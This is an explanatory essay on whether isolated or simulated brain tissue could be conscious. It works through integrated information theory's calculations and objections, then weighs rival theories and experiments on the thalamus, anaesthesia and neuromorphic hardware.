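Grown tissue and simulated fragments differ in ways that affect how much one can tell us about the other.

| | Organoid or trained culture | Simulated fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | Living cells with their full chemistry, often stressed by the conditions | Only what the modeller includes |
| Development | Grows from stem cells and usually stays at a fetal stage | Built in a finished state, often modelled on older animals |
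| Input | None, unless researchers add electrodes, other organoids or a host animal | Whatever the modeller chooses, usually including constant background drive |
| Lifespan | Months, sometimes years; researchers can't pause it and resume later | Usually seconds or minutes of simulated time; can be paused, saved and restarted |
| Copies | Each takes months to grow and differs from the others | Identical copies, limited only by computing power |

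The evidence about rhythms and learning applies fairly well to simulated circuits. Organoids oscillate without input from a body, and cultures adapt to feedback in ways that a simple mechanism could explain. So if a simulated column produced theta waves or improved at Pong, that alone would be little reason to think it had experiences.

The immaturity of organoids suggests that they lack experience, but this reassurance doesn't extend to emulated circuits. An organoid resembles a small piece of fetal cortex, and its lack of blood vessels keeps it small. The original Blue Brain column is smaller still, but it models the cells and wiring of a rat two weeks after birth, and its builders can enlarge it without having to supply it with blood. *Human organoids that mimic brain development grown for years in lab*, in Nature, reports that researchers have started to keep organoids alive much longer,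 so the reassurance may weaken for living tissue too.

If experience requires living tissue, only the organoid could have it. If organisation is enough, a detailed simulated column in a waking-like state could be the greater worry, since a laboratory can run thousands of identical copies in the time it takes to grow one organoid.

Kagan and colleagues don't claim that the random pulses in DishBrain were unpleasant for the cultures, and the simpler explanation of their results doesn't require it. But if the pulses were unpleasant, the random noise that keeps a simulated column active might be unpleasant for the column too.

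## What does integrated information theory say about a fragment?

Slow waves, networks in brain scans and learning in a dish are all indirect evidence about experience, and it's hard to know how well any of them applies to a fragment. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, is more direct. According to IIT, whether a physical system has experience depends only on how its parts affect one another, and a formula determines whether any given system has it, including one that can't report anything.

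Integrated information theory implies that a block of living cortex might gain an experience of its own when someone cuts it out of a brain. It also implies that a simulation of the same block on an ordinary computer would have no such experience, however detailed it was.

### From experience to causal power

The current version of the theory starts from features that every possible experience supposedly has. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) lists five besides the fact that experience exists: an experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite borders, and has an internal structure. For example, if you wake up and see a white wall and your bed, you see one scene rather than two half-scenes, and the scene leaves out the wall behind your head.

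Albantakis and colleagues then turn each feature into a requirement on physical systems. They take physical existence to be causal power, the ability both to be affected and to produce effects, and look for systems that have this power over themselves.

1. Choose a candidate set of units, such as some neurons, and treat everything outside it as background.
2. Find the past state and the future state that the set's present state most strongly picks out.
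3. Cut the set into parts, replace the signals that crossed the cut with random noise, and measure how much causal power the set loses. The cut that makes the least difference, relative to the number of connections it could sever, gives the set's score, $\varphi_s$ ("small phi").
4. Do the same for every other candidate. A candidate that scores higher than every candidate it overlaps with is a complex, and only complexes have experience.
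5. Work out which groups of units within the complex have causes and effects of their own, and how these overlap. Albantakis and colleagues identify this structure with the experience itself. Adding up its components gives Φ ("big phi"), the amount of experience.

$\varphi_s$ determines which systems have experience, and Φ determines how much they have. A system can have a high value of one and a low value of the other. Six units in a ring, each copying its neighbour, have a $\varphi_s$ of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65. Six units in a more densely connected lattice, each with a different role, reach a Φ of 11,452.

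Step 4, the exclusion postulate, matters most for fragments, and it has changed over time. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) allowed a small complex to lie inside a larger one with a lower score. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) ruled out overlapping complexes. But even under the 2008 definition, a set inside a larger set with a higher score was not a complex.

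### The formula, with two switches

For a given cut, the score is the smaller of two quantities, one about the future and one about the past:

$$\varphi_e = p(\text{future}\mid\text{now})\,\log_2\frac{p(\text{future}\mid\text{now})}{p_{\text{cut}}(\text{future}\mid\text{now})}$$

$$\varphi_c = p(\text{past}\mid\text{now})\,\log_2\frac{p(\text{now}\mid\text{past})}{p_{\text{cut}}(\text{now}\mid\text{past})}$$

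Here "future" and "past" are the states found in step 2, and $p_{\text{cut}}$ is the probability after the cut. The calculation of $p(\text{past}\mid\text{now})$ treats all past states as equally likely beforehand. The unit is the ibit, or intrinsic bit.

If two switches copy each other perfectly and both are on, both will be on at the next step with probability 1. If we cut one link, the switch that has lost its input becomes random, the probability falls to 1/2, and the loss is 1 ibit. If we cut both links, the probability falls to 1/4 and the loss is 2 ibits. The loss per connection is 1 ibit in both cases, and Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by taking the larger total, so $\varphi_s$ is 2. The calculation for the past gives the same result. Either switch alone scores 0, because its next state doesn't depend on its own present state.

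The pair is therefore a complex, and physically removing the links would leave no complex. Taking the system apart removes the experience, as a parts-first strategy requires, but only if the parts have no loops of their own.

### Four units that become two subjects

*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) describes a network of four units, A, B, C and D, whose parts do have loops. Each unit is on or off, and all four are currently off. The units form a ring, and each connects to the next unit with weight 0.4, to the previous unit with weight 0.3, to itself with weight 0.2 and to the unit opposite with weight 0.1. The units are noisy, so one whose inputs are all off stays off with probability 0.953. The paper reports a $\varphi_s$ of 0.339 for the whole network.

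They don't give values for its parts, but the same formula supplies them if we hold the outside units off. Consider A and B. The probability that both stay off is 0.9074. Given that both are off now, the probability that both were off before is 0.3948. The weakest link runs from B to A, and cutting it lowers 0.9074 to 0.8197. The score is therefore

$$\varphi_s = 0.3948 \times \log_2\frac{0.9074}{0.8197} \approx 0.058.$$

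Now suppose someone cuts every connection between the pair AB and the pair CD and replaces each lost input with a constant "off" signal.

| Candidate | $\varphi_s$ in the whole network | $\varphi_s$ after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Any single unit | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| A and B, or C and D | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Neighbours on opposite sides of the cut | 0.058 | 0 |
| Units opposite each other in the ring | 0.016 | 0 |
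| Any three units | 0.055 | 0 |
| All four units | 0.339 | 0 |

Before the cut, only the four units together form a complex. Afterwards, AB and CD are each a complex, and so each a subject, because nothing that overlaps with them scores higher. The score of AB hasn't changed, because the formula already treated C and D as fixed background. AB has become a subject only because the larger complex that included it no longer exists.

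Replacing the lost connections with random signals instead of a constant "off" signal raises the score of AB to about 0.18, if the calculation treats the random signals as noise in the units themselves. The constant signal had kept both units so close to off that neither could affect the other much. Driving an isolated circuit with random background input may therefore raise its score, at least in a network like this one.

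These numbers come from the 2023 formula, which Mayner, Marshall and Tononi revised in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (April 2026). They argue that a perfectly predictable system has no alternatives available to it, so it can't make a difference to itself and should score zero. They cap $\varphi_s$ with an extra term, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of the state that the system picks out. The score for the two perfect switches drops from 2 ibits to 0. If each switch instead copies the other correctly 90% of the time, the pair's score drops from 1.37 to 0.30. The four-unit network's score drops only from 0.339 to 0.280, and its pairs stay at 0.058, so cutting it still creates two subjects.

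### A column inside a brain and outside it

Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the main complex in the human brain lies mostly in the back of the cortex, where neurons with specialised roles form a dense lattice. A column of visual cortex would belong to this complex and have no experience of its own, like the pair AB in the intact network. Albantakis and colleagues think the regions outside the main complex may split into many much smaller complexes, so columns there might already be separate subjects.

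If someone cuts the visual column out and keeps it alive, the larger complex no longer includes it. The column then either becomes a complex itself or splits into smaller ones along its weakest connections. On IIT, removing tissue can therefore create a subject that didn't exist before, though probably one with far less experience than the person or animal the tissue came from. This contradicts the parts-first strategy's assumption that removing tissue from a brain can only reduce the experience present.

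The state of the tissue affects how large the new subject could be. Albantakis and colleagues say that in early slow-wave sleep, the dense connections between groups of neurons may stop having any causal effect. So on this theory, as on others, the slow waves in isolated slabs and hemispheres are evidence that such tissue doesn't form one large complex.

Under integrated information theory, a quiet slice whose neurons would still respond to one another could have some experience, perhaps like a sense of empty space. A drug that stopped every neuron from firing would end that experience. Albantakis and colleagues distinguish an inactive unit, which is off but could have been on, from an inactivated one, which can't change state. In a network of five units, turning one off lowered Φ only somewhat from 22.26, but fixing the same unit in the off position removed it from the complex and reduced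 Φ to 3.35.

A fragment's score also depends on its wiring. A system scores zero if some part of it only sends signals or only receives them, so a purely one-way circuit can't be a complex as a whole and breaks up into smaller ones. Weakly linked modules also separate, which is how the theory explains why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness. A retina would therefore score lower than a cortical column of the same size, though living retinas have some lateral feedback loops.

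Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that, according to IIT, all matter belongs to some complex at any given moment, and nearly all of these complexes have minimal content. Finding a complex in a slice would therefore not be alarming by itself. For someone who accepts IIT, the question about a fragment is how rich its experience is.

The theory gives little help with valence. Albantakis and colleagues leave mood off their list of essential features because we can conceive of experiences without it. Barrett and colleagues find it hard to see how the theory could capture the capacity for suffering. A system could have a very high Φ and feel neither good nor bad.

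### Why nobody can compute the score of a column

The four-unit example took only a few lines of arithmetic because it was small. A set of $n$ units can be split into two parts in $2^{n-1}-1$ ways, which gives 7 splits for four units and 511 for ten. For the roughly 31,000 neurons of the original Blue Brain column, the number of splits has more than 9,000 digits.

That covers only one candidate. To apply exclusion, one has to score every subset, of which there are $2^n-1$. Summed over all of them, the number of two-way splits is

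$$\frac{3^n - 2^{n+1} + 1}{2},$$

which is 25 for four units and about 1.7 billion for twenty. For the 302 neurons of a roundworm it is around $6 \times 10^{143}$. The actual formula requires even more work, since it also considers splits into three or more parts and cuts that block signals in only one direction.

Computing Φ is even harder. A complex of $n$ units can have up to $2^n-1$ groups with irreducible causes and effects, and up to $2^{2^n-1}-1$ relations between them. The six-unit lattice had 27 such groups and more than 1.5 million relations.

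Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't well defined for a real brain, so a faster computer wouldn't solve the whole problem. The formula requires the probability of each next state given only the present one. Suppose we describe a column by which neurons are firing now. Whether a neuron fires next also depends on its voltage and open channels, which reflect earlier input, so the present firing pattern doesn't determine the probabilities.

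Including every voltage and channel in the description would not avoid this problem, because the theory requires a search over all possible ways of grouping units, time steps and states, keeping whichever gives the highest score. If any of those descriptions depends on the past in this way, the formula gives no definite answer. Voltages cause another difficulty. The formula assumes that all states are equally likely beforehand, which makes no sense for a continuous quantity without firm limits.

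Barrett and colleagues say that nobody has computed Φ for any real physical system. Researchers calculate simpler measures from brain recordings instead, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. Barrett and colleagues call these measures proxies rather than approximations, because an approximation needs a well-defined target and a limit on the error. When researchers tested several proxies for Φ on the same simple models, one often rose while another fell.

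A laboratory therefore can't use the theory to certify that a slice or a column is safe. It can only make rough comparisons, for example that a circuit with many loops probably scores higher than one whose signals mostly run one way.

### The simulated column and the computer

The score belongs to a physical system, so for a simulated column we have to apply the formula to the computer that runs it. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discuss the Blue Brain approach in *Consciousness* (2014). They grant that a detailed simulation could reproduce all the relevant interactions in a brain, but deny that it would be conscious. They compare it to a simulation of a giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer.

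The argument depends on the claim that two systems can do the same thing while having different causal structures. Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three small circuits that are wired differently. Each counts eight inputs and then switches on an output, as a tollbooth might count coins, and each passes through an equivalent sequence of eight internal states. One has a Φ of 21.01 and another has a Φ of 3.64. The third has a one-way connection that makes it reducible, so it splits into three tiny complexes.

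Graham Findlay and colleagues extended this to a programmable computer in 2024. As Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Only what exists can cause*, a circuit of four logic gates forms a single complex. A simple computer of 117 gates can simulate the circuit exactly, but the computer as a whole has zero integrated information. Parts of the computer do form small complexes, whose structure is unrelated to the simulated circuit.

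Tononi and Koch suspect that larger computers are similar. Each transistor connects to only a few others, so the machine would probably split into many small complexes that exist on the timescale of its clock. These complexes would exist whatever program the machine ran. On this view, running the Blue Brain column on a conventional supercomputer adds no welfare risk, even if the column is joined to a simulated thalamus.

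Applying the theory's mathematics to the simulated network instead of the hardware would make a simulated column a candidate for experience. Tononi and his colleagues reject this approach because they think a simulated network has no causal power of its own. Barrett and colleagues describe a weaker form of IIT that treats integration as a useful sign of consciousness, but not as identical to it. A functionalist could accept this weaker form and still worry that a well-integrated simulation might be conscious.

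### Neuromorphic chips

IIT doesn't require living cells for consciousness, so its conclusion could change on neuromorphic hardware, which copies some features of nervous systems in its circuits. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's.

Only some chips described as neuromorphic would qualify. SpiNNaker, built in Manchester, uses ordinary small processors that each update many simulated neurons in turn. Its physical wiring doesn't match the network's, so the argument about conventional computers still applies. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, whose voltage rises and falls as it receives signals. If those circuits affect one another in the same pattern as neurons in a column, the hardware has much of the causal structure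 that the theory requires.

Under the 2026 revision, a digital chip whose gates always behave predictably would score zero when we treat the gates as the units. But Mayner and colleagues point out that larger units can still have alternatives, because many detailed states of the hardware may correspond to one state of the larger unit. Analogue circuits are noisy by nature, so the revision is less likely to rule them out.

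If IIT is right, a laboratory that moved an emulated column from a supercomputer to an analogue chip to save electricity could therefore create a subject of experience, even if the model and its output hardly changed. Ethics reviewers who examined only the model would miss this.

### Objections and replies

In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the theory would make a sufficiently large grid of logic gates more conscious than any person, which he took to be absurd. If each gate is connected to its neighbours, enlarging the grid can raise its Φ without limit, even if every gate stays off.

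Tononi accepted that the grid would be conscious, in a reply subtitled "the conscious grid". He thinks its experience would be like staring at a blank wall, and that our own experience of space comes from grid-like areas of cortex. Barrett and colleagues add that the grid's experience would never change and would contain only empty space. They propose describing consciousness by several quantities, such as average Φ, how much the contents vary over time and how complex they are. An inactive grid has a high value only for average Φ.

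This reply makes the conclusion less absurd, but it means that Φ doesn't measure how much consciousness there is in any ordinary sense. If an experience of nothing but empty space can have a huge Φ, a high Φ for a piece of cortex wouldn't show that the piece had much of a mental life.

An odd consequence of exclusion is that a link to something outside a subject can end that subject. Marshall and colleagues describe another network in which the pairs AB and CD are more strongly connected internally and more weakly connected to each other. The whole scores 0.148 and each pair scores 0.235, so the pairs remain two subjects despite the links between them. If someone gradually strengthened those links, the whole would at some point score higher than the pairs. One larger subject would then replace the two, even if the last change was tiny.

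The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that this contradicts the theory's own starting point. If an experience exists for itself, its existence shouldn't depend on what lies outside it. Barrett and colleagues reply that existing for itself means not depending on any observer's point of view, which is compatible with depending on outside matter. That removes the contradiction, but the consequence still seems strange. Two columns might each have experience until a modeller joined them on an analogue chip. Neither would then have experience, although almost nothing inside them had changed.

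Tim Bayne has also questioned whether the theory's axioms are self-evident truths about experience. Barrett and colleagues think exclusion is the only axiom that isn't obvious from introspection, though they find it reasonable. This weakens conclusions about fragments, because the claim that a column inside a brain has no experience of its own depends on exclusion.

Even if the axioms are true, more than one formula may fit them. In the 2026 revision, Tononi and his colleagues kept the same axioms, decided that their earlier mathematics had missed part of what the axioms required, and changed the score of a perfect copying loop from 2 to 0. Young theories do improve in this way, but until someone shows that only one formula fits the axioms, a precise verdict about a borderline system deserves little trust.

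Another objection is that if two systems behave identically and the theory calls only one of them conscious, no report or action could show that the theory is right. Defenders answer that behaviour was never the only evidence, since each of us knows our own experience directly. They say we can test the theory on human brains and then extend it to systems that can't report. The extension to fragments is therefore only as strong as the evidence from people. Barrett and colleagues note that this evidence supports the weaker form of IIT as well as the strong one, and arguably some rival theories.

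In September 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented the theory as well tested after an experiment compared it with a rival. They thought the experiment hadn't tested the theory's central claims. They also worried about the effect on decisions about organoids, coma patients and abortion. Critics and defenders continued the argument in print in 2025, and the critics again objected to the claim that consciousness exists almost everywhere in matter.

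The signatories had a good point about IIT's central claims, which nobody can test directly while Φ is undefined for brains. But "pseudoscience" is too strong for a theory that led to a useful clinical measure and makes some predictions that experiments can check. Worry about the theory's practical consequences isn't evidence against it. Someone who thinks IIT is probably wrong but still plausible can't say that isolated living cortex lacks experience on every plausible theory. IIT gives that person no reason to worry about simulating a column on an ordinary computer, but they have to rely on other theories to decide whether the simulation is safe.

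## Does connecting cortex to thalamus cross a threshold?

Recurrent processing theory, global neuronal workspace theory, higher-order theories and dendritic integration theory are rivals of integrated information theory. They tie experience to kinds of neural activity that a program might reproduce. Of the four, only dendritic integration theory gives the thalamus a central role. Experiments show that stimulating the thalamus can wake an anaesthetised animal, but they don't show that a cortex needs a thalamus to have experiences.

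### What a modeller adds with a thalamus

The thalamus contains many nuclei (clusters of neurons), and two modellers who both "add a thalamus" may add very different things.

- Relay nuclei, or first-order nuclei, pass signals from the senses to the cortex. The lateral geniculate nucleus does this for vision, and the ventral posterolateral nucleus for touch on the body.
- Higher-order nuclei get much of their input from the cortex and send signals back to it, often to a different area. Examples are the mediodorsal nucleus, which works closely with the prefrontal cortex, and a nucleus called POm, which serves touch in rodents.
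- Intralaminar nuclei lie in the central thalamus. They receive signals from the brainstem's arousal system and connect to wide areas of cortex. The central lateral nucleus is one of them.

The reticular nucleus, a thin shell of inhibitory neurons, surrounds much of the thalamus. The axons of thalamic cells excite it on their way to the cortex, and it inhibits those cells in return.

According to *The shape of the human language-ready brain*, the thalamus receives far more input from the cortex than from the sense organs. Some connections between thalamus and cortex make their target neurons fire, while others adjust how readily those neurons respond. A thalamocortical loop can therefore carry information from one cortical area to another, or it can change the state of the cortex without conveying information about the world. Changing the cortex's state looks more like an enabling role, and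 a simulated background current might be able to fill it instead.

The one-way input that most simulated columns receive imitates only a relay nucleus.

### What the four theories require

In vision, signals first sweep from the primary visual cortex to higher visual areas in roughly a tenth of a second. Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that this sweep is unconscious, and that experience begins when higher areas send signals back and the areas influence one another. The exchange doesn't have to reach the frontal cortex, which matters for reporting an experience rather than having it. On this theory, a model of a few connected visual areas could be enough for experience, even without a thalamus.

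It's less clear what the theory implies about a single column. If any feedback loop counts, nearly every simulated circuit qualifies, and so do two neurons that excite each other. Lamme had in mind feedback that organises a scene, for example by separating a figure from its background. An isolated column probably does too little of this. The 32-area macaque model is a more serious candidate, but the theory sets no threshold for how much feedback is enough.

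On global neuronal workspace theory, specialised processes work unconsciously until one of them gains access to a network that broadcasts its content to the others. The broadcast begins with ignition, a sudden and self-sustaining rise in activity. Bayne and colleagues say that on this theory an island of awareness would need ignition across parietal and frontal circuits or their functional equivalents. A column has neither the circuits nor the equivalents, while a whole simulated cortex, such as the one on Fugaku, has the long connections but would also have to ignite. Allowing functional equivalents creates a difficulty, because a modeller could connect a few small modules to a hub that broadcasts to all of them. Defenders of the theory would have to accept that this toy system is conscious or explain what it lacks.

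Higher-order theories hold that a mental state, such as seeing red, is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Nothing in a column of touch cortex obviously does this. A whole cortex might represent its own states, but probably only if its detailed wiring came from a brain that had developed the ability, since random connections are unlikely to produce it. An accurate emulation of an adult's cortex is therefore a better candidate than a larger but generic network.

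Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed dendritic integration theory in 2020. It concerns the pyramidal neurons of layer 5, which carry much of the cortex's output. Each has its cell body deep in the cortex and a long apical dendrite that reaches the surface. Inputs near the cell body carry mostly sensory information, while the far end of the dendrite receives feedback from other areas. This feedback can strongly affect when the cell fires if the two ends are coupled, but has little effect otherwise. Aru, Suzuki and Larkum hold that conscious processing requires coupling, and that higher-order thalamic nuclei help to maintain it. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, they chose these cells because loops between cortical areas and loops through the thalamus meet there.

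| Theory | Column alone | Whole cortex alone | Cortex with thalamus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Only if feedback within one column counts | Probably, if sensory areas exchange signals | Much the same as cortex alone |
| Global workspace | No, unless a tiny network can have a workspace | Only if activity ignites across distant areas | The same, though ignition may be easier |
| Higher-order | Very unlikely | Only if the cortex represents its own states | The same |
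| Dendritic integration | Only if something else keeps the dendrites coupled | Only if something else keeps the dendrites coupled | Possibly, if the model has higher-order nuclei and neurons with dendrites |

According to the first three theories, connecting cortical areas to one another matters more than connecting them to a thalamus. A laboratory that builds a whole cortex first and adds the thalamus later would therefore already have taken the step that should worry a workspace theorist.

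### The Cogitate test

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Cogitate Consortium's experiment comparing the two theories. News coverage of the experiment led to the 2023 "pseudoscience" letter. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure, and neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

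The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds at a time. The researchers used fMRI with 120 of them and magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone could see the pictures clearly, and many of the pictures were irrelevant to their task.

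One prediction concerned where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A program using signals from electrodes implanted at the back of the brain could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture lasted. With prefrontal electrodes, accuracy was about 70%, and only from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds after the picture appeared. The prefrontal signals gave no usable information about which way a face was turned, although participants saw this too. That is a problem for the claim that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences.

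The theories also made different predictions about timing. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared. In the planned analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both bursts. Integrated information theory predicted activity at the back of the brain that lasted as long as the picture, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed it. But the theory also predicted that visual areas would stay synchronised throughout, and they didn't. The planned measure of connections between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex went against workspace theory, but a different measure that the researchers tried afterwards supported it.

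Ferrante and colleagues note that the failed predictions about the prefrontal cortex also count against higher-order theories on which this region supplies the content of experience, but not against versions on which it only makes content held elsewhere conscious. Recurrent processing theory also predicts that the back of the brain holds the content, and a local version of it may share the prediction about timing. That version gets only partial support, because information about a face's orientation faded after half a second even when the face stayed on the screen.

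The experiment tested each theory's claim about where in the brain experience occurs but left its mathematical or computational core largely untested, so a defender can keep the core and revise the location. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of workspace theory have already published their own interpretation of the data. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a further test in monkeys and mice.

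The main limitation for fragments is that every participant was awake and had a working thalamus, so the results show where an intact brain holds information about a picture but can't show what the back of the cortex would experience alone. Still, they make it somewhat riskier to call a model of visual cortex safe merely because it has no prefrontal cortex.

### Waking anaesthetised monkeys

The best causal evidence about the thalamus comes from macaques. Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) recorded simultaneously from the central lateral nucleus and all layers of frontal and parietal cortex in awake, sleeping and anaesthetised animals, as described in *Thalamus modulates consciousness via layer-specific control of cortex*. Firing in the thalamus and the deep layers of cortex rose and fell with the level of consciousness. Stimulating the nucleus woke animals under stable anaesthesia.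 *Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* reproduces some of the data, including 90 stimulation sites in one monkey and an example recorded during 50 Hz pulses.

Two other groups have had similar results. *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues, 2022) reports that arousal switched on and off with the current, and that activity increased in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. In *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, Bastos and colleagues (2021) used 180 Hz pulses in monkeys anaesthetised with propofol. They scored waking from 0 to 6 according to whether the monkey opened its eyes, moved its limbs more and blinked at puffs of air. Stimulation raised the score and partly reversed the electrical signs of unconsciousness.

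Open eyes and moving limbs show arousal, which isn't the same as experience, as the vegetative state illustrates. Tasserie and colleagues therefore also tested how the monkeys' brains responded to sounds. Stimulating a different site, in the ventral thalamus, didn't wake the animals, but *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that the researchers had no sound-test data for that site under anaesthesia. The two sites can therefore be compared for arousal but not for awareness.

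More thalamic activity doesn't always mean more consciousness. The review *Thalamus and consciousness* describes an awake primate in which stimulating the central lateral nucleus at some frequencies caused periods of disturbed consciousness resembling absence seizures, in which a person briefly stares and stops responding. In another experiment, activating the same nucleus with light aroused the animals at high frequencies and made them stop moving at low ones. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) deliberately used thalamic stimulation to reduce consciousness in macaques. Connecting a simulated thalamus to a simulated cortex might therefore make the cortex less likely to have experiences, depending on how the thalamus fires.

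Regular pulses carry no information about the world, so whatever the monkeys perceived on waking must have depended on other activity. This suggests that the central thalamus enables experience by putting the cortex into the right state, as Bayne and colleagues proposed for the midline nuclei. But the monkeys' loops between thalamus and cortex were intact, and if the pulses worked by restarting them, the loops could still be part of what experience consists of. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to produce the same cortical activity without a thalamus, and then find some way to tell whether experience had returned.

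### Cutting the dendrites off from the cell body

In a study published in 2020, Suzuki and Larkum tested how anaesthesia affects individual layer 5 neurons in mice. They used light to excite the far ends of the neurons' apical dendrites. This made the cell bodies fire strongly in awake mice, but not under any of the three anaesthetics tested. ECN Berlin summarises the experiment in *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*.

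They could also produce the decoupling by blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors and acetylcholine receptors in the cortex, or by silencing the higher-order thalamus. Metabotropic receptors act through chemical reactions inside the cell, so their effects last longer than those of an ordinary fast synapse. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* identifies the silenced nucleus as POm and the drug as muscimol. *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers* (Bast, Guest and colleagues, 2025) also linked the thalamus to coupling within cortical neurons.

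Decoupling could explain how anaesthesia removes consciousness while leaving neurons able to fire, but the experiment doesn't show that it does, since anaesthetics change many other things. The sevoflurane paper lists ketamine, isoflurane and urethane among the drugs that make these dendrites less excitable, yet people under ketamine sometimes have vivid experiences. If their dendrites are decoupled at the time, experience doesn't require coupling. Those who think it does can reply that the dose matters and that nobody knows what the mice experienced.

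For a simulation, the receptor result is as important as the thalamic one. If the thalamus keeps dendrites coupled by acting on receptors, a modeller could reproduce the effect without a thalamus by changing the dendrites' ion channels. According to dendritic integration theory, making this change in an existing simulated column would then cross the threshold.

The usual background noise might not have this effect. The Blue Brain modellers inject it at the cell body, so their column can fire as it would in a waking animal even if its dendrites contribute little. A modeller can check this by repeating the mouse experiment in software, stimulating the far ends of the dendrites and seeing whether the cell bodies fire. The networks with billions of neurons are built from point neurons, which have no dendrites to couple, so they fail this theory's test even if they include a thalamus.

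### Recordings from the human thalamus

Unlike monkeys, patients with implanted electrodes can say what they perceived. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded from such patients' thalamus and prefrontal cortex at the same time. The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* describes the task. Patients looked at gratings so faint that they saw them only some of the time, then waited through a delay in which they couldn't prepare their answer. Activity that distinguished seen from unseen gratings appeared earlier and was stronger in the thalamus's intralaminar and medial nuclei than in its ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex.

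Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) go too far in *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* when they call these nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception and say that the study overturned the traditional focus on the cortex. Activity that comes first isn't necessarily the cause of an experience, and people may miss a faint grating because their attention or alertness dipped just before it appeared. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* gives some support to this explanation. In six patients, the phase of slow rhythms in the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex predicted whether they would detect an upcoming stimulus, and the thalamus accounted for the prefrontal cortex's contribution.

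Other recordings link activity in the thalamus to conscious perception. *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* reports on seven patients whose intralaminar thalamus produced a distinctive voltage change when they reported seeing a face. The change came between two scalp EEG signals that researchers associate with seeing. *Subcortical correlates of consciousness with human single neuron recordings* found single neurons in the thalamus and nearby structures that responded differently to faint touches depending on whether the patient noticed them.

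Together these studies make it likely that the thalamus helps determine what an awake person notices. They all compare one perception with another in people who were conscious throughout, so they provide little evidence about whether a cortex without a thalamus would be conscious of anything.

### Models that already join the two

If connecting a simulated cortex to a simulated thalamus is the threshold, modellers had crossed it by 2008, when Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman published a model with a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. They based its long-range connections on a scan of a human brain and its local wiring on cat visual cortex. The model had several thalamic nuclei, a six-layered cortex, and neurons with branching dendrites. Its synapses could undergo lasting changes, unlike those of the models in the earlier inventory. It produced waves and rhythms that Izhikevich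 and Edelman had not explicitly built in.

That model has feedback between distant areas, so it meets a loose reading of recurrent processing theory, though its million neurons have not learned to perceive anything. It also has the long connections that a workspace needs, but its spontaneous rhythms aren't evidence of ignition. Nothing in its design suggests that it represents its own states. It has dendrites and a thalamus, but that doesn't show whether the thalamus controls the coupling of the dendrites.

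The later Blue Brain model of the thalamus is much more detailed but leaves out the cortex. In *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles*, Iavarone, Simko and colleagues (2023) simulated about 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses from the mouse's ventral posterolateral and reticular nuclei. Artificial spikes replace the input from the cortex, and no signals go back to it. When the researchers switched those spikes off for half a second and then on again, the circuit moved from waking-like firing to rhythms like the sleep spindles that the disconnected hemispheres lacked. On its own, the model meets none of the four theories' requirements, except perhaps recurrence in its loosest sense.

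Iavarone and colleagues included only core cells, the type in relay nuclei that projects to the middle layers of the cortex. They left out the matrix cells of higher-order nuclei, which reach the upper layers. So even if someone connected this thalamus model to the Blue Brain column, it would lack the cells that matter most to dendritic integration theory.

The rebuilt version of the column in NetPyNE connects cortex and thalamus in both directions, and its thalamus includes POm. Of the detailed models, it comes closest to the circuit Suzuki and Larkum studied. But if the model's thalamus acts only through fast synapses, it lacks the slower signalling they blocked. The model is also still a single column, with no distant areas to form a workspace.

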